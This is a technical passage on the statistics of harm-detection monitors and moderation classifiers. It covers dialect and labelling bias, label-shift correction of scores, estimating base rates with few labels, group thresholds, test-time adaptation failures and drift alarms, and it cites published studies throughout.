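Suppose 1% of messages are truly harmful in both groups, but annotators also mark another 4% of B's messages as harmful because they misread B's dialect. The measured base rates are again 1% and 5%. A classifier that reproduces the labels perfectly wrongly flags 4% of B's messages. A classifier that flags 1% of each group's messages could be entirely correct, but it would seem to miss 80% of the harm in B on the company's test set. The theorem still holds, but its errors are disagreements with biased labels.

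There is good evidence of this kind of bias. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five collections of tweets. The classifiers tended to flag tweets in African American English (AAE) as abusive at substantially higher rates than tweets in Standard American English. A real difference in rates of abuse could produce the same pattern, so this result alone doesn't show that the labels were wrong. Sap et al. (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, tested the labeling more directly. Annotators were significantly less likely to call the same tweets offensive when told they were in AAE, so the ratings depended on more than the tweets' content.

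Annotators' beliefs also affect the labels. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) had 641 people rate 15 posts and 173 people rate a larger set of 571. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to rate anti-Black posts as toxic and more likely to rate AAE as toxic. Such annotators would make Black users' posts look more harmful and overlook abuse aimed at those users. Hiding the author's dialect from the classifier might reduce the needless flags, but it wouldn't restore the missing labels for anti-Black abuse.

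Adragna and colleagues report that in CivilComments, about 28% of comments that mention Black people are labelled toxic, compared with 11% of all comments. Some of that difference is probably real rather than an artefact, because racist abuse often mentions its target.

Even when the gap is entirely an artefact, alignment may not correct it. In the example, a classifier with equal flag rates disagrees with the labels on at least 400 messages whether it flags 1% or 5% of each group. If the groups are the same size, training therefore does not favour the correct rate of 1%. If the classifier flags 5%, B's 400 needless flags remain and A gets another 400. Training favours the lower rate only if A, the group with accurate labels, sends more messages than B. Even then, B's labels don't distinguish the fifth of "harmful" messages that are truly harmful from the rest.

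### Training a classifier to ignore dialect

In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) tested whether adversarial training could reduce false flags on AAE. They first trained a small recurrent network normally as the classifier, then added an adversary that tried to recognize AAE. In this second phase, they put 95% of the weight on fooling the adversary.

They trained on FDCL18, a collection of about 100,000 tweets, and DWMW17, the keyword-based Davidson collection that Bose and colleagues also used. An automatic tool inferred which tweets were in AAE. They also tested on BROD16, a sample of 20,000 tweets associated with African American users, and assumed that all of them were harmless. That assumption is reasonable but not exact, since about 2% of these tweets contained words from a list of hate terms, compared with about 20% in the hate-speech datasets.

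The table gives the share of harmless AAE tweets that each classifier called offensive or abusive.

| Training data | Test tweets | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDCL18 | FDCL18, AAE only | 20.9% | 17.7% |
| FDCL18 | BROD16 | 16.4% | 14.3% |
| DWMW17 | DWMW17, AAE only | 38.3% | 42.6% |
| DWMW17 | BROD16 | 23.7% | 24.3% |

When the classifier was trained on FDCL18, the adversary kept about 430 of the 20,000 BROD16 tweets from being flagged as toxic, and overall accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. When it was trained on DWMW17, the adversary didn't help. Annotators had marked 97% of the AAE tweets in the DWMW17 test set as toxic, compared with 71% in FDCL18. Xia and colleagues suggest that the 49 AAE tweets in DWMW17 not marked toxic were too few for a fair test. That explains the uncertain result on DWMW17 itself but not the lack of improvement on BROD16. If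 the training data was similarly one-sided, the classifier had hardly any examples of harmless AAE to learn from.

The improvement on FDCL18 is encouraging but hard to interpret. Xia and colleagues don't report how much abusive AAE the classifier missed or how often it wrongly flagged other tweets, so it may have just flagged fewer tweets of every kind. The adversary could still recognize AAE fairly well, since its accuracy fell by no more than about 10 points. When training continued beyond that, accuracy on hate speech dropped sharply.

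### Dialect and language gaps in newer systems

Larger and newer models haven't solved the problem. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, were about 4% less accurate on African American Language than on White Mainstream English.

In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) studied harm classifiers using prompts matched across dialects. They had a language model rewrite 4,616 image-generation prompts in five English dialects. Every version of a prompt described the same picture, so the base rate of harm was the same in every dialect.

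An open-source filter called NSFW-T wrongly flagged 15.6% of harmless prompts in Standard American English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English. Random typos that changed the prompts' embeddings by a similar amount had almost no effect, so the filter wasn't just reacting to unfamiliar text. OpenAI's moderation service missed more harmful prompts in Jamaican English than in Standard American English, catching 25.4% and 30.0% respectively. Kim and colleagues machine-translated the prompts and did not have native speakers check them, so the differences might be larger or smaller for real users.

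They also trained a small filter. When all the training prompts were in the standard dialect, the filter's false positive rate on other dialects differed from its rate on the standard dialect by 11.5 points on average. When 1% of the training prompts were in other dialects, the difference fell below 0.2 points. This suggests that a few correctly labelled examples can narrow the gap more than an adversary can. However, the harmful prompts came from one benchmark and the harmless ones from a collection of image captions, so the filter may have learned to tell the two collections apart. Real moderation data would probably require more examples.

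Guard models also behave differently across languages. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested three of them in eleven languages on hateful statements without slurs or profanity and on harmless statements that resemble hate speech.

| Guard model | Language | Harmless statements flagged | Hateful statements missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | English | 26.2% | 8.6% |
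| Qwen3Guard 8B | Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Hindi in Latin script | 19.9% | 77.1% |
| PolyGuard | English | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| PolyGuard | Arabic | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| PolyGuard | Hindi in Latin script | 56.7% | 40.0% |

Both models could hardly tell harmful Hindi text from harmless Hindi text, with an AUROC of 0.54, so the fact that Hindi speakers had the lowest rate of false flags doesn't show that they were treated best. Changing the threshold or equalizing the flag rates would only trade false flags for missed harm, or the reverse. The task was possible, since native speakers had a balanced accuracy of 0.92 on the same texts.

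The tests use short, artificial statements, and the guard models were built to judge requests to a chatbot, not hate speech. Sabadin and colleagues are affiliated with a company that sells systems for detecting harmful behaviour. They did not test its products, but they have an interest in showing that existing methods fall short.

### Telling a true gap from a labelling artefact

Before deciding whether to align its features, a team should check whether the gap in base rates is real. It should start with random samples from each group, because a keyword search can create a gap by itself. The 97% figure for AAE in DWMW17 isn't the rate of abuse in AAE generally.

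The team can then have people relabel the samples in two ways. In blind relabelling, annotators don't see the author's profile, and they judge some messages after a fluent speaker has rewritten them in a standard dialect. If the rewritten versions get milder labels with the same meaning, the dialect influenced the original labels. In relabelling with context, annotators who speak the dialect see the original message and the surrounding conversation. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger (2025)* used African American annotators fluent in African American Vernacular English (AAVE) to check emotion classifiers. By their labels, a popular model wrongly detected anger in 60% of cases for AAVE and 25% for General American English.

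Both methods can mislead. Rewriting may remove a threat along with the dialect, and *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) warns that telling annotators about an author's race or dialect can reinforce their biases. A gap that disappears under both methods is much more likely to be an artefact than a gap that disappears under only one.

Relabelling gives a corrected base rate for each group. If r is the share of messages originally labelled harmful, a the share of those that annotators confirm, and b the share of supposedly harmless messages that they now call harmful, then

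corrected base rate = r·a + (1 − r)·b

Suppose the annotators confirm all of A's labels but only 40% of the harmful labels in B, and find no harmful messages labelled harmless. B's rate falls from 5% to 2%, so three of the four percentage points of difference came from labelling errors. The team still has to check the messages labelled harmless, because if 1% of those in B were actually harmful, B's rate would be almost 3%.

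Measuring each group's error rates takes more data. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that with ten groups, 100 cases in each and a true error rate of 10% everywhere, the highest and lowest measured error rates would differ by about 9 points by chance. Reliably detecting a group whose error rate is 10 points worse takes about 200 cases per group. To measure missed harm, those cases must be harmful, and if 1% of messages are harmful, a team would have to label about 20,000 random messages to find 200.

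If the gap remains after relabelling, the team should train on the correct labels and compare false positives and missed harm in each group, rather than force equal flag rates. If the gap disappears, it is best to correct the training labels, or at least add correctly labelled examples from the affected group. Adversarial training is a reasonable stopgap when the team can't relabel enough data, provided it checks the result against the relabelled sample. In the mixed case, where B's rate falls to 2%, full alignment would replace the labelling error with a new one, because it would hide the difference that remains. If the classifier can't recognize harm in one group's language, as with Hindi in Latin script, the team needs more data in that language whether or not the base rates differ.

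## How can a monitor be corrected for a new base rate?

When only the base rate has changed, a company can keep its monitor's features and correct the scores with a single multiplication, but it first has to find out the new base rate, which is harder.

### The odds correction

The odds of harm are the probability that an item is harmful divided by the probability that it is harmless. By Bayes' rule, the odds for an item x depend on the base rate π and on how much likelier x is among harmful items than among harmless ones:

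p(harmful | x) / p(harmless | x) = π/(1 − π) × p(x | harmful) / p(x | harmless)

Under label shift, the last fraction is the same in the source and the target. Dividing the target's equation by the source's cancels it and leaves

target odds = source odds × [π_T/(1 − π_T)] / [π_S/(1 − π_S)]

In the running example, the base rate falls from 30% to 2%, so the multiplier is (1/49)/(3/7) = 1/21. A message with a calibrated score of 0.90 has odds of 9 in the training data and 9/21 on live traffic, which is a probability of 0.30.

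| Calibrated score at a 30% base rate | Corrected score at 2% |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.045 |
| 0.90 | 0.30 |
| 0.95 | 0.475 |
| 0.99 | 0.825 |

With more than two classes, the company multiplies each class's probability by its new base rate divided by its old one, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023) use this as the second step of their correction in *RLSbench*.

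The correction also changes where to set the threshold. Suppose that missing a harmful message is ten times as bad as flagging a harmless one. Flagging is then the better choice whenever the probability of harm is above 1/11, or about 9%. On the training mix, that means flagging every message that scores above 0.09. On live traffic, it means flagging only messages with an uncorrected score above 0.68. If the company kept the old threshold, it would flag some messages with less than a 0.5% chance of being harmful.

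The correction multiplies every item's odds by the same number, so it doesn't change the ranking of items, the AUROC, or the available combinations of true and false positive rates. If a coded threat scores lower than a harmless joke, it still will afterwards. The correction therefore couldn't have made the probes that Tsatsos tested any better at separating harmful prompts from benign ones that only sound harmful. If a company has already chosen its threshold by measuring precision and recall on live traffic, correcting the scores makes them easier to interpret but doesn't change which messages the monitor flags.

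The formula also needs calibrated scores, which many classifiers don't produce. In *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, Wu and Resnick (2024) checked Perspective API, Google's widely used toxicity classifier, against human labels and found that fewer than half of the comments that scored 0.5 were toxic. Before applying the formula, a company can fix this by fitting a curve on held-out source data that converts each score into the observed share of harmful items.

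Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker tested the correction in 2002, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*. They trained small neural networks on three medical datasets with equal numbers of positive and negative cases, then tested them on data where only 20% of cases were positive. The table shows their accuracy.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | Corrected with an estimated base rate | Corrected with the true base rate |
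|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 67.4% | 76.3% | 78.3% |
| Breast cancer | 91.3% | 92.0% | 92.6% |
| Liver disorders | 68.0% | 75.7% | 79.1% |

The gain was smallest for breast cancer, where the uncorrected network was already good. The correction can change the classification only of items with middling scores, and a network that separates the classes well gives few items such scores.

### Estimating the base rate without labels

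As before, a monitor's flag rate is

q = π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR

Under label shift, the company can take the TPR and FPR from held-out source data, and it can measure q by counting. Solving for the base rate gives

π = (q − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

With a TPR of 0.90, an FPR of 0.05 and 6.7% of traffic flagged, the estimated base rate is (0.067 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05) = 2%. This is the two-class version of the method of Lipton and colleagues, who invert the whole confusion matrix to handle any number of classes. Epidemiologists used a similar estimator for imperfect screening tests in the 1960s. The method doesn't need calibrated scores, but it does need a classifier that can tell the classes apart. As TPR and FPR get closer, the denominator shrinks and magnifies every error in the numerator.

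When harm is rare, the estimate is very sensitive to the false positive rate. If the false positive rate on live traffic is actually 0.06, the true base rate is 0.007/0.84, or about 0.8%, and the company's estimate of 2% is more than double the true value. One extra false flag per hundred harmless messages is a small conditional shift that the company could easily miss.

Sampling error alone can make the estimated base rate unreliable. If the company measured its false positive rate on 7,000 harmless source messages, the 95% margin of error is about half a percentage point. The base-rate estimate is then uncertain by about 0.6 points in each direction, however much live traffic the company analyses. That might be tolerable if the base rate is 2%, but it would make the estimate useless if the base rate is 0.1%.

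A stricter threshold makes the base rate estimate less sensitive to errors in the FPR. Suppose the TPR is 0.60 and the FPR is 0.005 at that threshold. If the monitor flags 1.69% of traffic, the estimated base rate is 2%. If the live FPR is again a fifth higher than expected, at 0.006, the true base rate is 1.8%.

The company can also use several thresholds to check its assumption of label shift. If the assumption holds, they should all give the same estimate, apart from sampling error, so a clear disagreement is evidence of conditional shift. Lipton and colleagues suggest a more general check in which the company reweights the source data to the estimated base rate and tests whether its features now match live traffic. Neither check is conclusive. For example, if a new kind of harmless message gets the same scores as real abuse, the estimate rises by the same amount at every threshold.

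Saerens and colleagues use the scores themselves instead of counting flags. Their method has four steps:

1. Start with the source base rate as the estimate.
2. Correct every live score with the odds formula, using the current estimate.
3. Take the average of the corrected scores as the new estimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

Suppose the company's monitor gives only two scores, 88.5% for flagged messages and 4.3% for the rest. These scores are calibrated because they match the share of each group that is harmful in the training data. On live traffic, where the monitor flags 6.7% of messages, the base-rate estimate starts at 30%, falls to 10.0%, 5.5%, 4.0% and 3.3% over the first four rounds, and takes 13 rounds to get within 0.1 percentage points of 2%.

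The procedure finds the base rate that makes the live data most likely. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) points out that the procedure uses the classifier's outputs in place of the true probabilities. Badly calibrated scores can therefore bias the result.

In the original experiments, the iterative method usually beat the confusion matrix. On simulated data with a true base rate of 20%, it overestimated the rate by 3.3 points on average, compared with 6.6 for the confusion matrix. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the confusion matrix, because Saerens and colleagues calculated it on the same data they had used to train the network. A network usually makes fewer mistakes on its training data than on new data, so their estimate of the false positive rate was probably too low. Lipton and colleagues avoid this by setting half the labelled data aside. The choice of method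 hardly affected accuracy after correction.

The lowest base rate in those simulations was 10%, and both methods overestimated it, at 14.7% and 18.1%. Errors of that size would be more than twice as large as a base rate of 2%.

Correcting for a change that hasn't happened can also make a classifier slightly worse, so both teams recommend testing for a change first. Under label shift, the simplest test is to check whether the flag rate on live traffic differs from the rate on held-out source data by more than chance would explain.

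### When the scores keep their meaning

In the two-score example, the first round gave an estimate of 10%, which is the average of the uncorrected scores. That estimate would be right if a score of 0.885 still meant an 88.5% chance of harm on live traffic. Wu and Resnick call this assumption a stable calibration curve. If it holds, the company shouldn't apply the odds correction. So the company could estimate a base rate of 2% or 10% from the same traffic, depending on what it assumes.

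Wu and Resnick simulated both situations with a strong and a weak classifier. The last two columns show what each assumption led to.

| What really stayed the same | Classifier | True share of positives | Estimate assuming label shift | Estimate assuming a stable calibration curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance of each class | Strong | 60.0% | 60.2% | 52.6% |
| Appearance of each class | Weak | 60.0% | 60.5% | 23.9% |
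| Calibration curve | Strong | 59.7% | 63.1% | 58.2% |
| Calibration curve | Weak | 33.4% | 98.0% | 33.3% |

Even the weak classifier gave good estimates when the assumption was right. Under the wrong assumption, its estimates were very inaccurate, while the strong classifier's were still usable.

Wu and Resnick then estimated how toxic the comments on news stories were on three platforms in 2022. They collected comments about the same stories from each platform, so that differences in topic wouldn't distort the comparison. To calibrate Perspective API's scores separately for each platform, they used about 3,460 comments from August 2021, each labelled by five crowdworkers. They estimated that 12.93% of comments were toxic on YouTube, 9.39% on Twitter/X and 7.75% on Reddit. But toward the end of the year, Twitter/X was less toxic than Reddit if label shift held and more toxic if the calibration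 curve was stable. The choice of assumption created far more uncertainty than sampling error did.

Wu and Resnick got some evidence about which assumption was better by accident, when Perspective API began to return much lower scores for many comments in May 2022. They recalibrated the new version on the old labelled sample. The estimates that assumed a stable calibration curve barely moved, while those that assumed label shift fell sharply. Since comments probably didn't become much less toxic that week, the stable curve looks more plausible for toxicity. It also fits the idea that readers judge a comment by its words, so that the text determines the label. This evidence is indirect, though, because they had no labels from 2022 to check either set of estimates.

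Label shift is the more natural assumption for scams, because the intention comes before the text. A company that can't decide which assumption to use should label some live traffic. In a random sample of 500 messages, it would expect about 10 harmful ones if the base rate is 2% and about 50 if it is 10%.

### Published harm rates

AI companies have published few harm rates. The most detailed are in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). A follow-up post, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), didn't update them.

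| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

With more than 800 million weekly users, as Platformer calculated, 0.15% is 1.2 million people a week.

A monitor's base rate depends on whether it judges messages or users. The two suicide figures aren't quite comparable, because the user figure counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. OpenAI warns that all these figures may change materially as its methods improve, and that small differences in measurement can change them a lot.

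At a base rate of 0.05%, a monitor with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05 would have a precision of 0.9%. Even if its FPR were 0.1%, more than two-thirds of its flags would be wrong. For most monitors, the company also couldn't estimate such a low base rate from the flag rate, because it would have to know the false positive rate to within a few hundredths of a percentage point.

### How many labels does it take?

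Labelling a random sample of live traffic gives an estimate of the new base rate without any assumption about what has stayed the same. A sample with 100 harmful items gives the base rate to within about 20% of its value, for example 1.6% to 2.4% for a base rate of 2%. But finding that many takes about 5,000 labels at a base rate of 2% and 100,000 at 0.1%.

The company can save labels by stratified sampling, which means dividing traffic into groups by score and sampling some groups more heavily. It then weights each group by its share of all traffic. With two groups, the flagged and the unflagged, the estimate is

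π = (share flagged × harmful share of flagged) + (share not flagged × harmful share of the rest)

For a given number of labels, the Neyman allocation gives the most precise estimate. It gives each group labels in proportion to the group's share of traffic times √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of the group that is harmful. The company doesn't know p in advance, but a rough guess from a pilot sample is enough. In the running example, flagged messages are 6.7% of traffic and should get about 41% of the labels.

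| Base rate | Random labels | Stratified labels for the same precision |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5,000 | about 1,350 |
| 0.1% | 100,000 | about 27,000 |

The company needs to label some unflagged messages to estimate how much harm the monitor misses, even though about 370 flagged messages alone would contain 100 harmful ones. In the stratified sample of 1,350, it would expect to find about 148 harmful messages among the flagged ones and only two among the unflagged ones, but more than half of the remaining uncertainty comes from the unflagged ones. Dividing the unflagged messages further, so that those just below the threshold get more labels, would reduce that uncertainty.

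The company also has to apply the weights when it measures anything else. Without them, the monitor's recall appears to be 99%, because it caught 148 of the 150 harmful messages in the sample, but the weighted recall is 90%. Wu and Resnick similarly warn against reading the distribution of scores within each class directly from a sample chosen by score.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Pinterest uses every day to measure the share of views that go to content violating a policy. The system samples items with probability proportional to their views multiplied by their risk score, and a language model labels the sample. For the same number of labels, this method found 6 to 11 times as many violations as sampling by views alone.

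The weights add uncertainty, so the number of labels the company needs falls by less than a factor of 6 to 11. In a simulation, the same change yielded almost four times as many violations and narrowed the confidence interval by 46%, as much as having about 3.4 times as many labels would. But when Dobi and colleagues relied more heavily on the score by raising it to the fourth power, the interval became 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score.

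Pinterest uses a language model to label between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day for each policy area, enough to detect weekly changes of about 5% to 6.5% in prevalence. Few companies could pay people to label that many, and the model cut the cost per label by about 95%. But it makes mistakes, and when harm is rare, false positives matter most. If 0.1% of views are violating and the model wrongly marks 0.1% of harmless ones, about half the views it marks as violating are harmless. Dobi and colleagues therefore have people check a random part of the same sample. When the model's false positive rate is more than about a tenth of the measured prevalence, they correct the result with the same formula that converts a monitor's flag rate into a base rate.

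### One threshold or several?

A company whose monitor covers several populations can correct each population's scores separately. Applying one threshold to the corrected scores is the same as applying a different threshold to each population's original scores.

Suppose again that 1% of messages from group A and 5% from group B are harmful, that each group sends 10,000 messages, and that a miss counts ten times as much as a needless flag. Suppose also that the groups differ only by label shift, and that the scores of harmful and harmless messages form two bell curves far enough apart to allow a TPR of 0.90 at an FPR of 0.05. The table compares the best single threshold with the best separate thresholds for each group.

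| Threshold | Group | Harmful messages missed | Harmless messages flagged | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for both | A | 14 of 100 | 308 of 9,900 | 3.1% |
| One for both | B | 72 of 500 | 296 of 9,500 | 3.1% |
| Separate | A | 25 of 100 | 122 of 9,900 | 1.2% |
| Separate | B | 53 of 500 | 439 of 9,500 | 4.6% |

Separate thresholds reduce both kinds of mistake overall, but total loss falls by only about 9%. The monitor also becomes nearly four times as likely to flag a harmless message from B as one from A, purely because of what other members of B write. In A, it now misses 25% of the harm instead of 14%.

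That trade is often worth making for populations such as a public forum and a business product, or text and voice, because nobody is penalised for belonging to a social group. For groups defined by dialect, ethnicity or religion, a 9% saving seems a poor reason to give up equal false positive rates. The saving is also real only if the measured base rates are accurate, and biased labels can make two groups' base rates look different when they are the same.

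Separate thresholds can widen such a gap. In the example, the monitor catches 447 harmful messages in B and 75 in A, a ratio of almost 6 to 1, although the true ratio is 5 to 1. If the company updated its base rates from confirmed flags alone, it would overestimate B's base rate relative to A's and lower B's threshold again. It can prevent this by estimating the base rates from random samples of both groups.

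Even if two groups have equal base rates, different treatment can be justified when errors do more harm in one group. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the company automatically gives users stronger protections if they say they are 13 to 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18. If missing a sign of danger is five times as bad for a teenager as for an adult, the cutoff in the example falls from a 9% chance of harm to 2%. Such a policy depends on how well the company can identify teenagers, since mistakes will restrict some adults and leave some teenagers without the extra protection.

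Reviewers' time may limit the choice more than any of these considerations. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that couldn't keep up with the disturbing ChatGPT messages it had to read. A team that can review only 500 messages a day should rank messages by corrected probability and the severity of the possible harm, then start at the top. The base rate affects that order only when the team ranks messages from different populations together, in which case it again has to decide whether group membership should count.

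Separate thresholds also require many more labels. Finding 100 harmful items in each of ten populations with a base rate of 0.1% would take a million random labels. With fewer labels, the company would be setting its thresholds partly by chance, so small populations are usually better off sharing a threshold.

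## What if the population keeps changing, or users can influence the data?

A company can correct its monitor for a new base rate once it has measured that rate. But traffic keeps changing, and labels arrive late. Test-time adaptation methods update a model while it runs, using only the unlabelled items it receives.

### How a model adapts to unlabelled traffic

One common method matches feature statistics. Many image classifiers contain batch-normalization layers, which rescale each feature:

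normalized feature = (feature − mean) / standard deviation

The mean and standard deviation normally come from the training data, but an adapting model recalculates them from the latest batch of live items. If a new camera makes every picture darker, this removes the darkening.

The adapting monitor also performs a simple form of marginal alignment on every batch, so unequal base rates cause the same problem as before. Suppose one feature averages 0 for harmless messages and 10 for harmful ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each class. A cutoff of 5 separates them almost perfectly. If 30% of the training data is harmful, that cutoff is 0.43 standard deviations above the training mean. The monitor keeps its cutoff 0.43 standard deviations above the mean but recalculates the mean and standard deviation for each batch.

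| Large live batch | Harmless messages flagged | Harmful messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 30% harmful | almost none | almost all |
| 2% harmful | 18% | almost all |
| All harmless | 33% | – |
| All harmful | – | 33% |

The monitor would be almost perfect on every batch without adaptation. Adaptation makes it raise many false flags in a quiet hour and miss most of the abuse in a coordinated wave.

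Most language models normalize each item separately, which avoids this particular failure. They are still exposed to the other common method, entropy minimization, which trains the model to be more confident in its own outputs. If p is the predicted probability of harm, the entropy is

H = −p·log p − (1 − p)·log(1 − p)

Entropy is highest at p = 0.5 and zero when the model is certain. Tent, the best-known entropy-minimization method, adjusts the scale and offset of the normalized features to lower the average entropy of each batch. The rationale, according to *WISE-ATTA* (2026), a study of when an adapting model should ask for labels, is that many shifts make a model less confident without changing the class it predicts. But a model can also lower its entropy without learning anything useful, for example by inflating all the scores or pushing every item toward one dominant class (*ZeroSiam*,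 2025).

A run of items from one class encourages the second shortcut. *Parameter-free Online Test-time Adaptation* (Boudiaf, Mueller and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with two clusters of points. The first two batches come from one cluster, and each update moves the decision boundary further from it, because the model is more confident about points far from the boundary. When the third batch brings points from the other cluster, the boundary has already moved past them, so the model assigns them to the wrong class.

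A monitor whose traffic is 98% harmless gets runs of harmless items all the time. *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) distinguishes lasting changes in the population from correlation between neighbouring items. A monitor can face both, since the base rate may drift over months while abuse arrives in bursts.

### What happens when classes arrive in runs

*NOTE* (Gong, Jeong and colleagues, 2022) tested adaptation on corrupted photographs from ten classes, presented either in random order or in runs dominated by a few classes. The table gives error rates.

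| Method | Random order | Runs of similar classes |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 42.3% | 42.3% |
| Batch statistics only | 21.6% | 73.4% |
| Tent | 18.8% | 76.4% |
| LAME | 44.1% | 36.2% |
| NOTE | 20.1% | 21.1% |

Tent more than halved the error when the test data arrived in random order, but nearly doubled it when the data arrived in runs. It also raised the error on real driving footage, from 12.3% to 39.6%.

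LAME, the method of Boudiaf and colleagues, freezes the network and adjusts only its outputs. Within each batch, it keeps predictions close to the original ones while giving items with similar features similar predictions. Nothing carries over to the next batch, so mistakes can't accumulate. But LAME barely helps when classes are balanced and well mixed.

NOTE does change the network, but it uses a small memory of past items, which it balances by predicted class. Like RLSbench's correction, this balancing can backfire when harm is rare and most of the monitor's flags are wrong.

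These failures are hard to notice. In one experiment by Boudiaf and colleagues, Tent's entropy curves showed no clear sign of the problem at the two learning rates where the model collapsed. Settings that worked in one scenario could lower accuracy by up to 66 percentage points in another. Settings could also fail on a network of the same type from a different training run. With settings chosen on the original network, Tent's average accuracy was 49.7% on that network, compared with 52.1% without adaptation. With the same settings on the other network, it was 28.5%, compared with 53.4% without adaptation.

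Later methods are more stable. *Adapt in the Wild* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extends SAR, which ignores the most uncertain items and favours weights that can be disturbed without much change in the entropy of the predictions. It also penalizes features that duplicate one another and bias toward particular classes, which are both warning signs of collapse.

Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, trace the collapse to a skew in the classifier's predictions before adaptation begins. They moved a tumour classifier between hospitals where about half the images were normal. At one hospital it initially called 63% of them normal, and adaptation improved this to 52%. At another it initially called 85% normal, and adaptation raised this to 100%, so the classifier no longer found any tumours.

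Their remedy gives each *predicted* class equal weight in the entropy loss. It prevented collapse in all their hospital transfers, but those had balanced classes. If 98% of messages are harmless, correct predictions will be lopsided too. In the running example, half the pressure to become more confident would come from the monitor's flags, most of which are wrong.

No method was reliable in every setting. ROID averages the current weights with the original ones and corrects for class proportions (*In Search of Lost Online Test-time Adaptation*, 2023). When Nielen and colleagues tested it on corrupted images that arrived class by class, its accuracy was 86.4% with one network and 2.7% with another.

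Malware detection is a closer match to moderation, because malicious items can be rare and their creators try to avoid detection. *ADAPT* (Alam, Piplai and Rastogi, 2025) compared detectors that retrain on their own predictions. On one collection of Android apps, where about 4% of the test apps were malicious, the best fixed model had an F1 of 44.9 out of 100. Two self-training methods that don't keep the original training data scored 34.0 and 34.7. Their false positive rates were 9.9% and 7.8%, compared with less than 0.7% for the fixed models.

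Security researchers call it self-poisoning when a detector mislabels an app, trains on the mistake and becomes more confident in it. Alam and colleagues' method keeps the original labels and sets separate confidence cutoffs for malicious and benign apps. It scored 57.1, compared with 68.3 for the same type of model retrained on true labels. Careful self-training can therefore help while a company waits for labels, but it doesn't replace them.

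### Detecting failure without labels

Instead of adapting automatically, a company can wait for evidence that the monitor is failing. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, propose D3M, which measures disagreement between slightly different versions of a model:

1. Train the model with a final layer that represents a range of plausible predictions instead of a single one.
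2. On held-out data resembling the training data, draw many versions of the predictions and record the highest rate at which any version disagrees with the main model. Repeat this on many samples to find the normal range.
3. Do the same on live data, and raise an alarm if the disagreement exceeds, say, 90% of the normal values.

With 50 unlabelled items, D3M detected 99% of harmful shifts in tissue images, 74% in a remake of a standard image benchmark and 69% in heart-disease records. The heart-disease rate varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 points. D3M rarely raised an alarm on hospital records from later years, where the model's accuracy had hardly changed.

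Rare harm is harder to detect from disagreement. If 2% of messages are harmful, a sample of 50 contains one on average, so disagreement about harmful messages hardly affects the total. And if every version confidently classifies a new code word as innocent, there is no disagreement to measure.

A more basic weakness of alarms based on overall drift is that a harmful change can shift traffic far less than a harmless one. If a share ε of traffic is replaced by something new, the total variation distance between old and new traffic is at most ε. If abuse doubles from 0.1% to 0.2% of messages, the distance is at most 0.001. If a football tournament takes over 10% of conversations, the distance can reach 0.10, a hundred times as much, without any change in harm. An alarm sensitive enough to catch the abuse would go off constantly, and making it ignore the tournament would cause it to miss the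 abuse.

The monitor's flag rate isn't much better. With a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05, doubling the abuse raises the flag rate by only 0.085 percentage points. At 10,000 messages a day, random variation in the daily flag rate is more than twice that.

### DriftGuard's signals and updates

*DriftGuard* addresses this by combining overall drift with signals more closely tied to harm. The researchers tested it on Civil Comments, comparing comments from 2017 with earlier ones, and on a shift from the Jigsaw toxic-comment data to DynaHate, a collection of deliberately difficult hate speech. The table shows the main signals, with alarms in bold.

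| Signal | Needs human labels | Threshold | Civil Comments | DynaHate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between old and new text | No | 0.30 | 0.078 | 0.280 |
| Change in average uncertainty | No | 0.03 | 0.007 | **0.219** |
| Change in average predicted toxicity | No | 0.03 | −0.001 | **0.141** |
| Change in rate of identity attacks | Yes | 0.005 | **0.033** | Not available |
| Change in missed toxic comments, as a share of all comments | Yes | 0.005 | **0.012** | **0.131** |

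The overall text alarm didn't go off either time. On Civil Comments, neither did any other signal that works without labels. A company that relied on unlabelled traffic would have missed the change. *DriftGuard* suggests using delayed reviews or weaker indicators when labels aren't available, but the experiments don't test these substitutes.

Any one alarm triggers an update. This makes sense when the signals catch different failures, but it also makes false alarms more likely. If each of the seven thresholds had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, about 30% of routine checks would trigger an unnecessary update.

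Each update uses 800 recent comments:

- 280 toxic comments that the model scored low
- 200 toxic comments involving identity that the model was likely to miss
- 200 harmless comments that the model scored high
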